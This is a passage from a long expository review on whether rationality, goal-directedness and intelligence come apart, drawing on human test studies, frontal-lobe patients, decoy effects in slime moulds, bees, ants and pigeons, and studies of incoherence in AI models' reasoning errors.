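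They based the rationality factor on three other tests. In one, participants read a description of a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist activist, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In another, participants read a stereotypically male description of somebody drawn at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men, and then guess the person's sex. In the third, participants see four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and choose which two to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 4 could.

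The two factors correlated at 0.54. When Burgoyne and colleagues forced the correlation to be 1, as it would be if both sets of tests measured the same thing, their model fitted the data much worse. But the rationality factor is narrower than its name suggests. It accounts for 74 per cent of the differences in scores on questions like the one about Linda, but only 11 per cent on the card test, which was so hard that participants averaged less than one right answer out of ten. Burgoyne and colleagues also had to leave out a fourth test, which used questions much like the one about the virus, because people who did better on the other tests tended to do worse on it. They acknowledge that this result could be evidence against a single ability to be rational.

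Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built a much broader test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). Its 20 parts cover topics including overconfidence, inconsistent preferences, financial knowledge and belief in conspiracy theories. In his review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book that introduced the CART, Ritchie (2017) points out that total scores correlated at 0.695 with a combined score on tests of analogies, antonyms and word recognition. He mistakenly writes that the CART shares "over two thirds of its variance" with such tests. The shared variance is the square of the correlation, or 48 per cent.

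Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side, is at the other extreme. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was unusually dangerous to other drivers. The students were more likely to support an American ban when the car was German than a German ban when the car was American. In a review of such research, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) report that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

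| Measure of rational thinking | Correlation with intelligence | Share of the top tenth on one who fall below the median on the other |
|---|---|---|
| CART total, compared with three verbal tests (Ritchie) | 0.695 | about 5% |
| Three reasoning tests, with random error removed (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | about 14% |
| Single reasoning tasks (Stanovich and West) | 0.20 to 0.35 | about 36% to 26% |
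| Myside bias (Stanovich, West and Toplak) | near 0 | about half |

The last row is harder to interpret than the others because favouring one's own view is sometimes reasonable. A chemist who reads about an engine that runs on water is right to check the claim more carefully than she would check a report that fits what she already knows. Some of the apparent bias in the experiments may be caution of this kind, and intelligent people have no reason to show less of it.

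### Intelligence under another name?

Ritchie thinks the CART's own results refute the claim that IQ tests miss rationality. He accuses Stanovich and his co-authors of risking the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming two tests must measure different things because they have different names. He also expects that using a fuller IQ test and removing random error would bring the correlation closer to 1. He is probably right about the error, since the reliability of the CART's total score is about 0.86. If the verbal tests were equally reliable, correcting for error would raise the correlation from 0.695 to about 0.81, and fewer than 2 per cent of people in the top tenth on one trait would be below the median on the other.

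However, Burgoyne and colleagues removed random error from their data and still found a correlation of only 0.54, so the answer depends a lot on which tests researchers choose. People score higher on the CART if they know about numbers, money and risk, and higher on the verbal tests if they have a large vocabulary. Those who have read a lot and spent many years at school tend to have both, which may be why the two scores correlate so highly. The three tests from Atlanta also shared something that general intelligence did not explain, although their similar format could account for part of it.

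To show that a rationality score is useful, psychologists would have to use it to predict something that an IQ score can't. Ritchie is baffled that the CART's developers don't try to do this. Stanovich told Visser, in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*, that this was never their aim. He compares rationality with skill at driving, which includes braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road. Even if people who brake well also corner well, cornering is still part of driving well. This is a good defence of the concept, because it shows that rationality and intelligence are separable by definition. Hardly anybody disputes that, though, and it doesn't give an employer who already knows an applicant's IQ a reason to buy the CART.

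Better evidence comes from a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, which Burgoyne and colleagues describe. Scores on its decision-making tests correlated at 0.61 with scores on the visual pattern test, but after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, the decision-making scores still predicted who had experienced bad outcomes in life.

Stanovich's distinction between capacity and the disposition to use it has less support. In a study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, questionnaires about thinking habits explained only 3 per cent of the differences in rationality beyond what college admission scores explained. Resisting a first answer may also be partly an ability. Someone who says that the ball costs 10 pence may be unable to suppress that answer, not just unwilling to check it. In one of the attention tests from Atlanta, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen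 and participants must immediately look at the other side to catch a letter before it disappears. When Burgoyne and colleagues allowed for performance on this and similar tests, the correlation between rationality and reasoning with unfamiliar material fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

The most recent version of the objection is based on genetics. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports on research suggesting that irrationality may be just another measure of low intelligence. But two traits can share a genetic cause and still be distinct. For example, some genes affect both height and weight, but people can still be tall and thin.

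### A man who couldn't choose a restaurant

Test scores describe people whose abilities developed together, but brain injuries sometimes damage one ability and leave others intact. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant with a wife and two children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large benign tumour from behind his forehead, along with much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

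EVR's IQ after the operation was well above average, and he did well on tests of memory and language. But he put his savings into a business with a partner his family distrusted, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised. His marriage ended, and he soon remarried against his relatives' advice and divorced again. He also struggled with small decisions, and could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere without choosing one.

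EVR still knew how people ought to behave. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported in 1991 that when they gave him imaginary social problems, he could suggest as many solutions as healthy people and foresee the consequences of each. According to Damasio, EVR said after one such session that he still wouldn't know what to do. He resembles the retired teacher who knows about the better savings account but leaves the form in the drawer. The difference is that EVR had this trouble with nearly everything.

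EVR's case seems to show that a person can lose instrumental rationality without losing intelligence, but that depends on whether the tests measured all of his intelligence. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal injuries who scored normally or better on IQ tests but could not manage a simple list of shopping errands. They bought things in an inefficient order, broke rules they had understood and left errands undone. An IQ test presents short problems one at a time, and the examiner decides when to move on. Organising an afternoon of errands may require an ability that such tests don't measure. John Duncan and colleagues (1995) found that a standard IQ test can miss even a loss of ordinary problem-solving ability. Three patients with frontal damage had very high scores on the test, which draws partly on knowledge they had acquired before their injuries,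 but scored at least 20 points lower on puzzles with unfamiliar shapes. If EVR had a loss of this kind, he was less intelligent after the operation than his IQ suggested.

### Four decks of cards

Damasio and his colleagues wanted a laboratory test that would detect what IQ tests had missed in patients like EVR. In 1994 Antoine Bechara and colleagues published one, which became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry fines. Over ten cards, the fines add up to $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so players lose $250 overall on ten cards from A or B and gain $250 on ten from C or D.

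Healthy players usually tried all four decks and then came to prefer C and D. Patients with damage like EVR's kept returning to A and B. In 1997 the same laboratory reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it, while the patients did not. Three of the six patients could eventually say which decks were bad, but still chose them. Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on bodily feelings that warn people away from options with bad associations, and that without those feelings, knowledge may have no effect on what someone does.

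Critics have cast doubt on much of this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players in more detail and found that those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so they did not need an unconscious warning.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that in the original task the bad decks, A and B, look best at first because their large fines come only after several wins. Players have to learn to like these decks and then unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the fines came early, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble revising a first impression, which is closer to a failure of learning than to indifference about the future. Healthy players don't always behave as the theory expects either, since many of them like deck B, which loses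 money overall but has a fine on only one card in ten.

The card game is thus weaker evidence than EVR's life that someone can know what is best and fail to do it.

### Ability without initiative

EVR did a great deal, though mostly badly, whereas some people with damage deeper in the brain hardly do anything unless someone prompts them. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three such patients, who had recovered from poisoning that injured the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells that help to select and start actions. The patients could move almost normally, but left alone they might sit for hours doing nothing, and they described their minds as empty. They became active again when somebody spoke to them or gave them a task. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation, and neurologists now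 usually call it auto-activation deficit.

In 1988, Michel Habib and Michel Poncet described similar patients who had had small strokes in the same region. They emphasised that these patients had lost interest and feeling as well as activity. Tested intelligence is largely intact in many such patients, although some do worse on tests that require planning or changing strategy.

The testing itself explains part of the contrast. An examiner asks a question and waits for the answer, and this kind of prompting restores these patients' activity. In Chollet's formal model of intelligence, whoever sets the test likewise supplies the goal. The patients show that people can keep much of their ability to solve problems while rarely setting themselves problems to solve.

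Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) investigated which step fails by asking 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handgrip. When the researchers told them how hard to squeeze, the patients adjusted their grip as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease did. In another part of the experiment, squeezing harder won a larger share of a sum of money that varied between attempts. The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet both groups' skin responded to the larger sums in the same way, which suggests that the patients with auto-activation deficit still registered what the money was worth.

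The goal of winning money would explain very little of how hard these patients squeezed, by a measure like MacDermott and colleagues'. That doesn't mean they had no goals, because their skin responses suggest that some of them may still have valued the money without this affecting how hard they squeezed. Habib's patients, who lost interest in things they used to love, are better candidates for minds with few goals. But it is hard to tell from outside whether somebody no longer wants things or has only stopped acting on what they want.

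All these patients also acquired their knowledge when they were healthy. As children they wanted to talk, play and please their parents, and they learned a great deal by doing so. Their cases show that people can remain intelligent after they stop starting most activities themselves, but not that a child who never started anything on their own could become intelligent.

### Ability and character

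A person can pursue cruel goals rationally and energetically. If greater intelligence brought moral insight, as some moral realists expect, more intelligent people should on average be less callous. One could also guess the opposite, since clever people can get away with more.

Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested both ideas in 2013 by combining the results of 48 samples. The three "dark" traits they studied were Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). The average correlations between these traits and general mental ability were close to zero. If that is right, about half of the people in the top tenth for ability are more manipulative than the median person.

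Most studies of these traits rely on questionnaires, and skilled manipulators may hide the fact that they manipulate people. The questions are also mainly about methods and attitudes to others. Two equally manipulative people could have very different goals, such as paying for a hospital or buying a yacht. So the result is good evidence against a strong link between ability and kindness among people, but weaker evidence about their final goals.

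More intelligent people tend to be more patient. Researchers measure patience by offering choices such as $60 today or $100 in three months. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray (2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and the tendency to prefer the smaller, earlier reward. With a correlation of that size, about a third of the people in the top tenth for intelligence are still less patient than the median person. The meaning of the correlation is also unclear, because someone who takes the $60 may care less about the future, which is a difference in goals, or may fail to do what she would prefer on reflection, which is a failure of instrumental rationality.

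Experiments on cooperation make it easier to distinguish ability from goodwill. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) had 256 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12. After each round there is a 75 per cent chance that the same pair will play again, so a match should last four rounds on average.

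Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but not necessarily over a whole match. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect for the rest of the match. You can expect $4 \times 48 = 192$ points if you always cooperate, but only $50 + 3 \times 25 = 125$ if you defect from the start. Even a completely selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner.

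In an earlier experiment, Eugenio Proto and colleagues (2019) sorted players by intelligence, and only the high-scoring groups settled into cooperation. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues instead sorted players by how consistent their choices were, a kind of coherence that other researchers have also tested in animals. Before the game, each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out.

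Suppose that a player can afford 200 points in account A, 100 points in account B or any mixture in proportion, and chooses 50 in A and 75 in B. She has an even chance of getting 50 or 75 points. She could have had exactly the same chances by putting 75 points in A and 50 in B, which would have used only

$$\frac{75}{200} + \frac{50}{100} = 0.875$$

of her budget. Her consistency score for this one decision is 0.875, because she wasted an eighth of what she had. The full score also takes account of contradictions between decisions, like those in the circular preferences of the recruit who kept paying the dean. The average among the 256 players was 0.83. Scores were related to intelligence, but only mildly.

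By the later matches, the most consistent quarter of players cooperated nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for everyone else. The researchers attribute the difference to slips. One accidental defection can set off a long series of reprisals. To count slips, the researchers worked out which simple strategy each player seemed to be following, such as copying the partner's last move, and how often the player departed from it. In the second half of the session, the most consistent players departed from their strategy in 2.4 per cent of rounds and the others in 8.5 per cent.

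Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues argue that intelligence helps in a different way, by keeping players from losing track of what their strategy requires after the partner's move. That claim rests largely on earlier work by Proto and colleagues. The two ways of helping are less distinct in the new data, since the most consistent players also lost track less often (1.8 per cent against 3.8 per cent in the second half). These players also had the advantage of playing only against one another.

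Neither intelligence nor consistency predicted whether a player would cooperate in the first round, before anyone had learned how the game went. If able people were simply kinder, we would expect them to have cooperated more in that round. The experiment suggests instead that rational players are better at reaching and keeping an arrangement that benefits them, which purely selfish players would also want to do.

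### From people to other minds

Any combination of traits that occurs in a human being is possible for a mind, so EVR's case is relevant to machines too. Correlations among people, however, don't necessarily hold for other kinds of mind. Taller people are usually heavier, but a three-metre python is longer than any human being and lighter than most adults. Height predicts weight in people because their bodies have roughly the same shape. Correlations between people's mental traits may likewise depend on a structure that human minds share.

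A trait that never varies can't correlate with anything. Almost everyone minds pain, gets hungry and wants company, including the least and the most intelligent people in any sample. Intelligence might require these concerns, or we might have evolved them for other reasons, and comparing people can't show which. Such comparisons also can't show what happens far above the human range. For example, O'Boyle's 48 samples couldn't reveal a moral insight that came only with ten times the intelligence of any living person.

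These correlations may also come from the way people grow up. Schools teach children to do fractions, check their answers and wait their turn, so a child who misses a lot of school may fall behind in all three. This would make intelligence, rationality and patience correlate among adults even if none of them required the others. A program can learn fractions from worked examples without being taught patience.

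## Studies of animals and simple organisms

The studies of people can't show how little intelligence a creature needs to pursue goals or choose consistently, because every participant had a human brain. Biologists have looked for both abilities in insects, birds and the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no brain. It is a single cell that can spread over more than 900 square centimetres while it searches for bacteria and fungi to eat.

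*Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) reviews what a slime mould, a single cell, can do. When researchers filled a maze with slime mould and put out two pieces of food, most specimens connected the pieces by the shortest route within four hours. Other researchers exposed slime moulds to three ten-minute spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals. The slime moulds later slowed down when the next spell was due. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) found that a slime mould can also compare two options by sampling each repeatedly.

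The slime mould does this because each part of the cell contracts and expands rhythmically, faster near food and more slowly near harmful things such as bright light, and these contractions drive the flow of fluid inside the cell. An observer who assumed that the slime mould was after food would predict its movements much better than random guessing would. By the measure used for the mouse and its cheese, then, goal-directedness doesn't require a brain.

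### Adding a worse option

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether slime moulds also choose consistently. As National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes the experiment, they offered a patch of 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5 per cent oatmeal under a bright light. The slime moulds went to each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a patch of 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, which is plainly worse than the other dark patch. Few slime moulds took any interest in it, but about 80 per cent now went to the 3 per cent patch and about 20 per cent to the brightly lit one. The shift appeared in slime moulds that had gone hungry beforehand, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*

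Psychologists call the extra option a decoy. Restaurants use decoys when they list a very expensive wine to make the next most expensive one seem reasonable.

When a third food was added, the 3 per cent patch's share of the slime moulds' choices rose from a half to four fifths. This could not happen if each specimen had a fixed ranking of the foods, even if rankings differed between specimens. Any specimen that chose the 3 per cent patch out of three would rank it above both the others, so it would also choose it out of two. The slime moulds therefore violated what economists call regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the share of choices going to an existing one.

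The shift may be harmless. A slime mould that was exactly indifferent between the two original patches could choose between them in any way, including by reference to the third, and lose nothing. Experimenters often use closely matched options because a shift is easiest to see there, but inconsistency also does the least harm in those choices.

*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith, 2002) describes a similar test on animals with brains. Honeybees and grey jays chose between two options, and then among three. The added option was relatively unattractive and resembled one of the originals more than the other. The animals' choices broke the constant-ratio rule, which requires the relative popularity of two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Bees that make 60 visits to one flower and 40 to another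 would follow the rule if they made 54 and 36 once a third flower took 10, because the ratio is still three to two.

Both species shifted towards the option that the new one resembled, although one might expect the new option to take visits mainly from that one. The jays also chose it more often in absolute terms, so they violated regularity, as the slime moulds had.

The constant-ratio rule also holds for the model agent used to measure goal-directedness. How often it chooses A relative to B depends only on their utilities and its competence $\beta$:

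$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{\beta\,[u(A)-u(B)]}$$

The formula does not include a third option. An animal that breaks the rule may still be pursuing food, but no fixed utilities and level of competence will reproduce its choices exactly.

Decoys don't always have such a strong effect. Bateson (2002) gave starlings options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. The birds obeyed regularity and transitivity, although they favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three options were present. Hemingway and colleagues (2021) also mention decoy effects in frogs and fish, and say that biologists still don't understand well what conditions produce them.

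The effect can arise very early in information processing. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, violates both transitivity and regularity. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces these violations to single sensory neurons, in which one option alters the response to another. The slime mould has no neurons, so Beekman and Latty suggest that living things generally judge options by comparing them, whatever they are made of.

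### Ant colonies and single ants

When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and lead nestmates to the ones they like. The colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one site. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) offered colonies a choice between two nests and then added decoys. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the 26 colonies split about equally between the two nests, and the decoys made no difference.

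With only 26 colonies, chance would typically move the split by about 10 percentage points, so a small decoy effect could have gone unnoticed. An effect as large as the slime mould's would probably have shown up.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same difficult choice to whole colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after experiencing an unattractive third nest, the decoy, but the colonies did not. This is stronger evidence than the earlier result because it shows that the decoy affected the individual ants that make up a colony.

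Most ants in a colony visit only one site, so they can't make a misleading comparison, and Pratt thinks this ignorance protects the colony. In *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, Feinerman and Korman describe the colony as polling its scouts. Each scout gives the nest it has seen something like a single grade, based on the nest's size, entrance and light, and the colony's choice depends on how many ants each nest attracts.

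Colonies are also more rational than single ants in how long they take to decide. When two nests are nearly as good as each other, choosing the worse one does little harm, so a rational chooser should decide quickly. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that colonies do so, whereas single ants, like people, take longer when the options are similar in quality.

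In another experiment by Sasaki and Pratt, colonies were better than single ants at choosing between two nests of similar quality, but worse when the difference was obvious. On the easiest choices, single ants picked the better nest about 90 per cent of the time and colonies about 80 per cent, according to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds*. This is probably because scouts recruit other ants, who recruit more. If several scouts happen to find the poorer nest early, the colony may settle there before news of the better nest has spread.

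Spreading a decision over many parts does not guarantee consistency. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* observes that the slime mould, like an ant colony, decides collectively, through the reactions of its separate regions, but decoys still affect its choices. The ants' consistency seems to depend on how information reaches the group, and a colony can be more consistent than its members without any ant becoming cleverer.

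### Pigeons and the three doors

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is hidden behind one of three doors, and a player picks a door. The host then opens another door, always one without the prize, and offers to let the player switch to the remaining door. Most people stay with their first choice. They should switch, because the first choice is right only a third of the time, and whenever it is wrong the prize must be behind the other closed door.

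Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six hungry pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys. The pigeon pecked a key, one of the other two went dark, and the pigeon pecked again. If the second peck was on the right key, the pigeon got about three seconds' access to grain. The pigeons switched to the other lit key on 36.33 per cent of trials on the first day and 96.33 per cent on the thirtieth.

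Six students then played on a touch screen for points. Nobody told them a story about doors or mentioned switching. Over 200 trials, their rate of switching rose from 56.67 per cent in the first 50 to 65.67 per cent in the last 50. A player who switches at the later rate wins about 55 per cent of the time, whereas one who always switches wins 67 per cent.

Based on these averages, the goal of winning predicts the pigeons' final choices better than a random guess by 0.77 bits per trial, but the students' by only 0.07 bits. The less intelligent species was therefore much more predictable from its goal. However, the students may have had other goals, such as finding a hidden pattern, and points matter less to a student than grain does to a hungry pigeon.

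Herbranson and Schroeder also reversed the odds, so that staying won two thirds of the time. New pigeons reduced their switching from 30.17 to 4.33 per cent in 15 days, while new students barely changed theirs, from 30.00 to 27.67 per cent. The students seem to have been probability matching, which means choosing an option about as often as it wins. A stubborn attachment to their first choice can't explain the result, since it would have helped them here. A commenter on LessWrong's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma* also suggests probability matching and thinks the experiment may have little to do with the original puzzle.

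The pigeons also had far more practice, with up to 100 trials a day for a month. They learned because switching brought food twice as often as staying, and nothing suggests that they understood why. A person who works out the puzzle can choose to switch on the first trial. Herbranson and Schroeder excluded one student for already knowing the puzzle.

A later comparison cast doubt on the pigeons' advantage. College students came to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did, and most members of both groups did not learn to switch every time. When the experimenters raised the chance of winning by switching to 90 per cent, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly every time. The main difficulty may be noticing that switching wins two thirds of the time and staying wins one third. The pigeon studies show that trial and error can produce nearly optimal choices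 without much intelligence, but they don't establish that pigeons are generally more rational than people.

### When inconsistency is good policy

An animal's choices can look inconsistent because the experimenter has left something out. Suppose a bird can eat a berry, which provides 2 units of energy and takes one minute, or crack a nut, which provides 5 units and takes four minutes. Time spent on one food is time lost for finding others. If the bird could otherwise gain $g$ units a minute, a food with energy $e$ that takes $t$ minutes is worth

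$$e - g\,t$$

In a poor area where $g$ is 0.8, the berry is worth 1.2 and the nut 1.8, so the bird should crack the nut. In a rich area where $g$ is 1.2, the berry is worth 0.8 and the nut 0.2, so the bird should eat the berry.

Suppose there is also a dry seed that provides 1 unit and takes one minute. It is worth 0.2 in the poor area and −0.2 in the rich one, so it is never the best choice. But if such seeds occur mainly in rich areas, a bird that sees one should switch from the nut to the berry. An observer who didn't know where the seeds occur would report that a worthless decoy had reversed the bird's preference, even though the bird had been maximising its energy all along.

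*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows with a mathematical model that an animal that gains food as fast as possible can violate both transitivity and the rule that irrelevant options should not affect a choice. This is because the current options may disappear, and they also carry information about which options will come next. As BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains, the best policy can then be to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Unlike the recruit who kept paying the dean to exchange her contracts, the animal loses nothing through these circular preferences, because each pair of foods implies different future options.

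An animal's condition can matter as much as its surroundings. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trying them. A bird that has been sampling a poor decoy may therefore be hungrier than one that hasn't. In their experiments with starlings, the decoy affected the birds' choices when their condition differed between tests but not when it was the same. This needn't be irrational, since a hungry bird can sensibly choose differently from a full one.

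This defence could excuse any odd choice if biologists were free to invent a signal to explain it, much as some utility function fits any behaviour. They have to show that the decoy carries information in the animal's usual surroundings, or that the effect disappears when they control for hunger. Before applying the defence to the slime mould, for example, they would have to show what information a weak patch of oatmeal carries about the food to come. A rule that works well in the wild can also lead an animal to choose badly in a laboratory where the decoy signals nothing.

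### How large a goal can be

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposes comparing agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. For example, slime moulds and people both pursue food, but only people plan for retirement. Levin defines an individual by this ability so that the comparison can include cells, animals and machines. He calls the limit of an agent's goals in space and time its cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that light from an event can reach.

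In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin says that a single cell has a very small cone because its goals concern things such as its own metabolism and acidity. At the other extreme, *Bioelectric networks* gives the example of people who pursue planet-wide goals that they don't expect to live to see achieved. The retired teacher's hopes for her niece may also extend decades beyond her own death, though her other goals hardly extend beyond her garden.

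Levin also thinks that cells can jointly pursue a goal that none of them has alone. When a salamander loses a leg, the remaining cells build a new one, correcting its shape and length until it is complete, and then stop. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* attributes such goals to the compound agent rather than to its individual cells, much as the choice of a nest is made by an ant colony as a whole.

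Critics object that attributing goals to cells mistakes regulation for the pursuit of a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without wanting it warm, and a cell's chemistry may keep its acidity steady in much the same way. SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post, asks whether people who attribute purposes to cells are mistakenly taking a metaphor literally. It distinguishes teleology, the existence of purposes, from teleonomy, the mere appearance of them.

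The objection has force because even a marble can reach the same result from different starting points. It rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever someone releases it. In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested a more demanding test, which is whether something can get around an obstacle to reach its goal. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but they press against a card placed in the way. Romeo will climb a wall or find another way to Juliet. The marble and the filings fail this test. The slime mould does surprisingly well, since it can get out of a U-shaped trap between it and food. Beekman and Latty explain that it avoids the slime it has left behind, and that it gets stuck when it can't use this trail.

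Someone who thinks a goal requires a conscious wish will say that the slime mould still has none, and no experiment on its movements could settle that. Levin's scale is more useful for comparing how far into the future and over how large an area different systems regulate things, whether or not we call this pursuing goals. A larger cone does require more capability, because an agent can't pursue an outcome on another continent unless it can represent and influence that outcome. But this link is partly built into the definition, and it concerns the largest goals an agent *could* pursue. A person who could plan for the next century may care only about this afternoon, and one person may want to save a forest while another with an equally large cone wants to cut it down.

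## Experiments on AI models: capability and consistency

Ant colonies show that a group can choose consistently without much intelligence. Greater intelligence might still bring greater consistency, so that very capable minds act as though they had one goal. AI models are convenient for testing this because developers release the same design in several sizes, and researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times without it remembering its earlier answers.

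In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested instead that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of any single goal. He called this the hot mess theory. To test it, he had four people list a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well one fixed utility function could account for an entity's behaviour. He didn't tell the rankers what he expected to find.

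Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the second group tended to rank entries as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. AI models seemed much less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

The survey had only eleven rankers, all researchers whom Sohl-Dickstein knew personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions also asked about consistent goals and self-defeating behaviour, which are different things. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the more basic doubt that a crow may look incoherent only because it does many things people don't understand, while a sea anemone does so little that feeding and staying safe seem to explain all of it. He regarded the survey as a pilot study.

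Even if the rankings were right, a less coherent agent could be more effective. Suppose one agent has 10 units of ability and applies 90 per cent of it consistently, while another has 100 units and applies half of it consistently. The second agent is less coherent, but it applies 50 units of ability to its goals, compared with 9 for the first.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, working partly at the AI company Anthropic, gave AI models the same problems many times and checked whether the wrong answers agreed. They reason that a model that has firmly adopted the wrong goal should make the same mistake each time, while a model with no stable goal should make different ones.

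Statisticians separate the two kinds of mistake like this:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

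Suppose an old kitchen scale reads 200 grams too heavy on average, and its readings typically stray from that average by 100 grams. In kilograms, its squared bias is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A new scale reads only about 32 grams too heavy and strays by about 63 grams, so its squared bias is 0.001 and its variance 0.004. Their error-incoherence is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.04 + 0.01} = 20\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.004}{0.001 + 0.004} = 80\%$$

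The new scale has a tenth of the old one's error, with less bias and less scatter. But its incoherence is four times as high because its bias has shrunk proportionally more than its scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models took two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on advanced science and MMLU on general knowledge. The three commercial models also took SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and answered questions on topics such as whether they would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question because their estimates stabilized at about that number. In the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the sample questions that a model saw first.

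There is no average of answer B and answer D, so for multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities that a model gave to all the options. The software test is easier to follow, because a repair either passes an automatic check or fails it. If a model's repairs pass a particular check with probability $p$, then

$$\text{error} = 1-p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)$$

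and variance divided by error is simply $p$. For a single check, then, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass where the last one failed. Over many checks, it is roughly the chance that a failure picked at random would become a pass on another try.

The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared each model's attempts at the same question, splitting them into those longer and those shorter than its median for that question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model that has started to go astray may write more because of it.

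A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it more, because the average of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance and the same bias. If we weighed flour four times on the new scale and took the average, the variance would fall from 0.004 to 0.001 and the incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. An agent usually can't average its actions this way once it has deleted a file or sent a letter.

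The results for size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), were more accurate than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the data were noisy.

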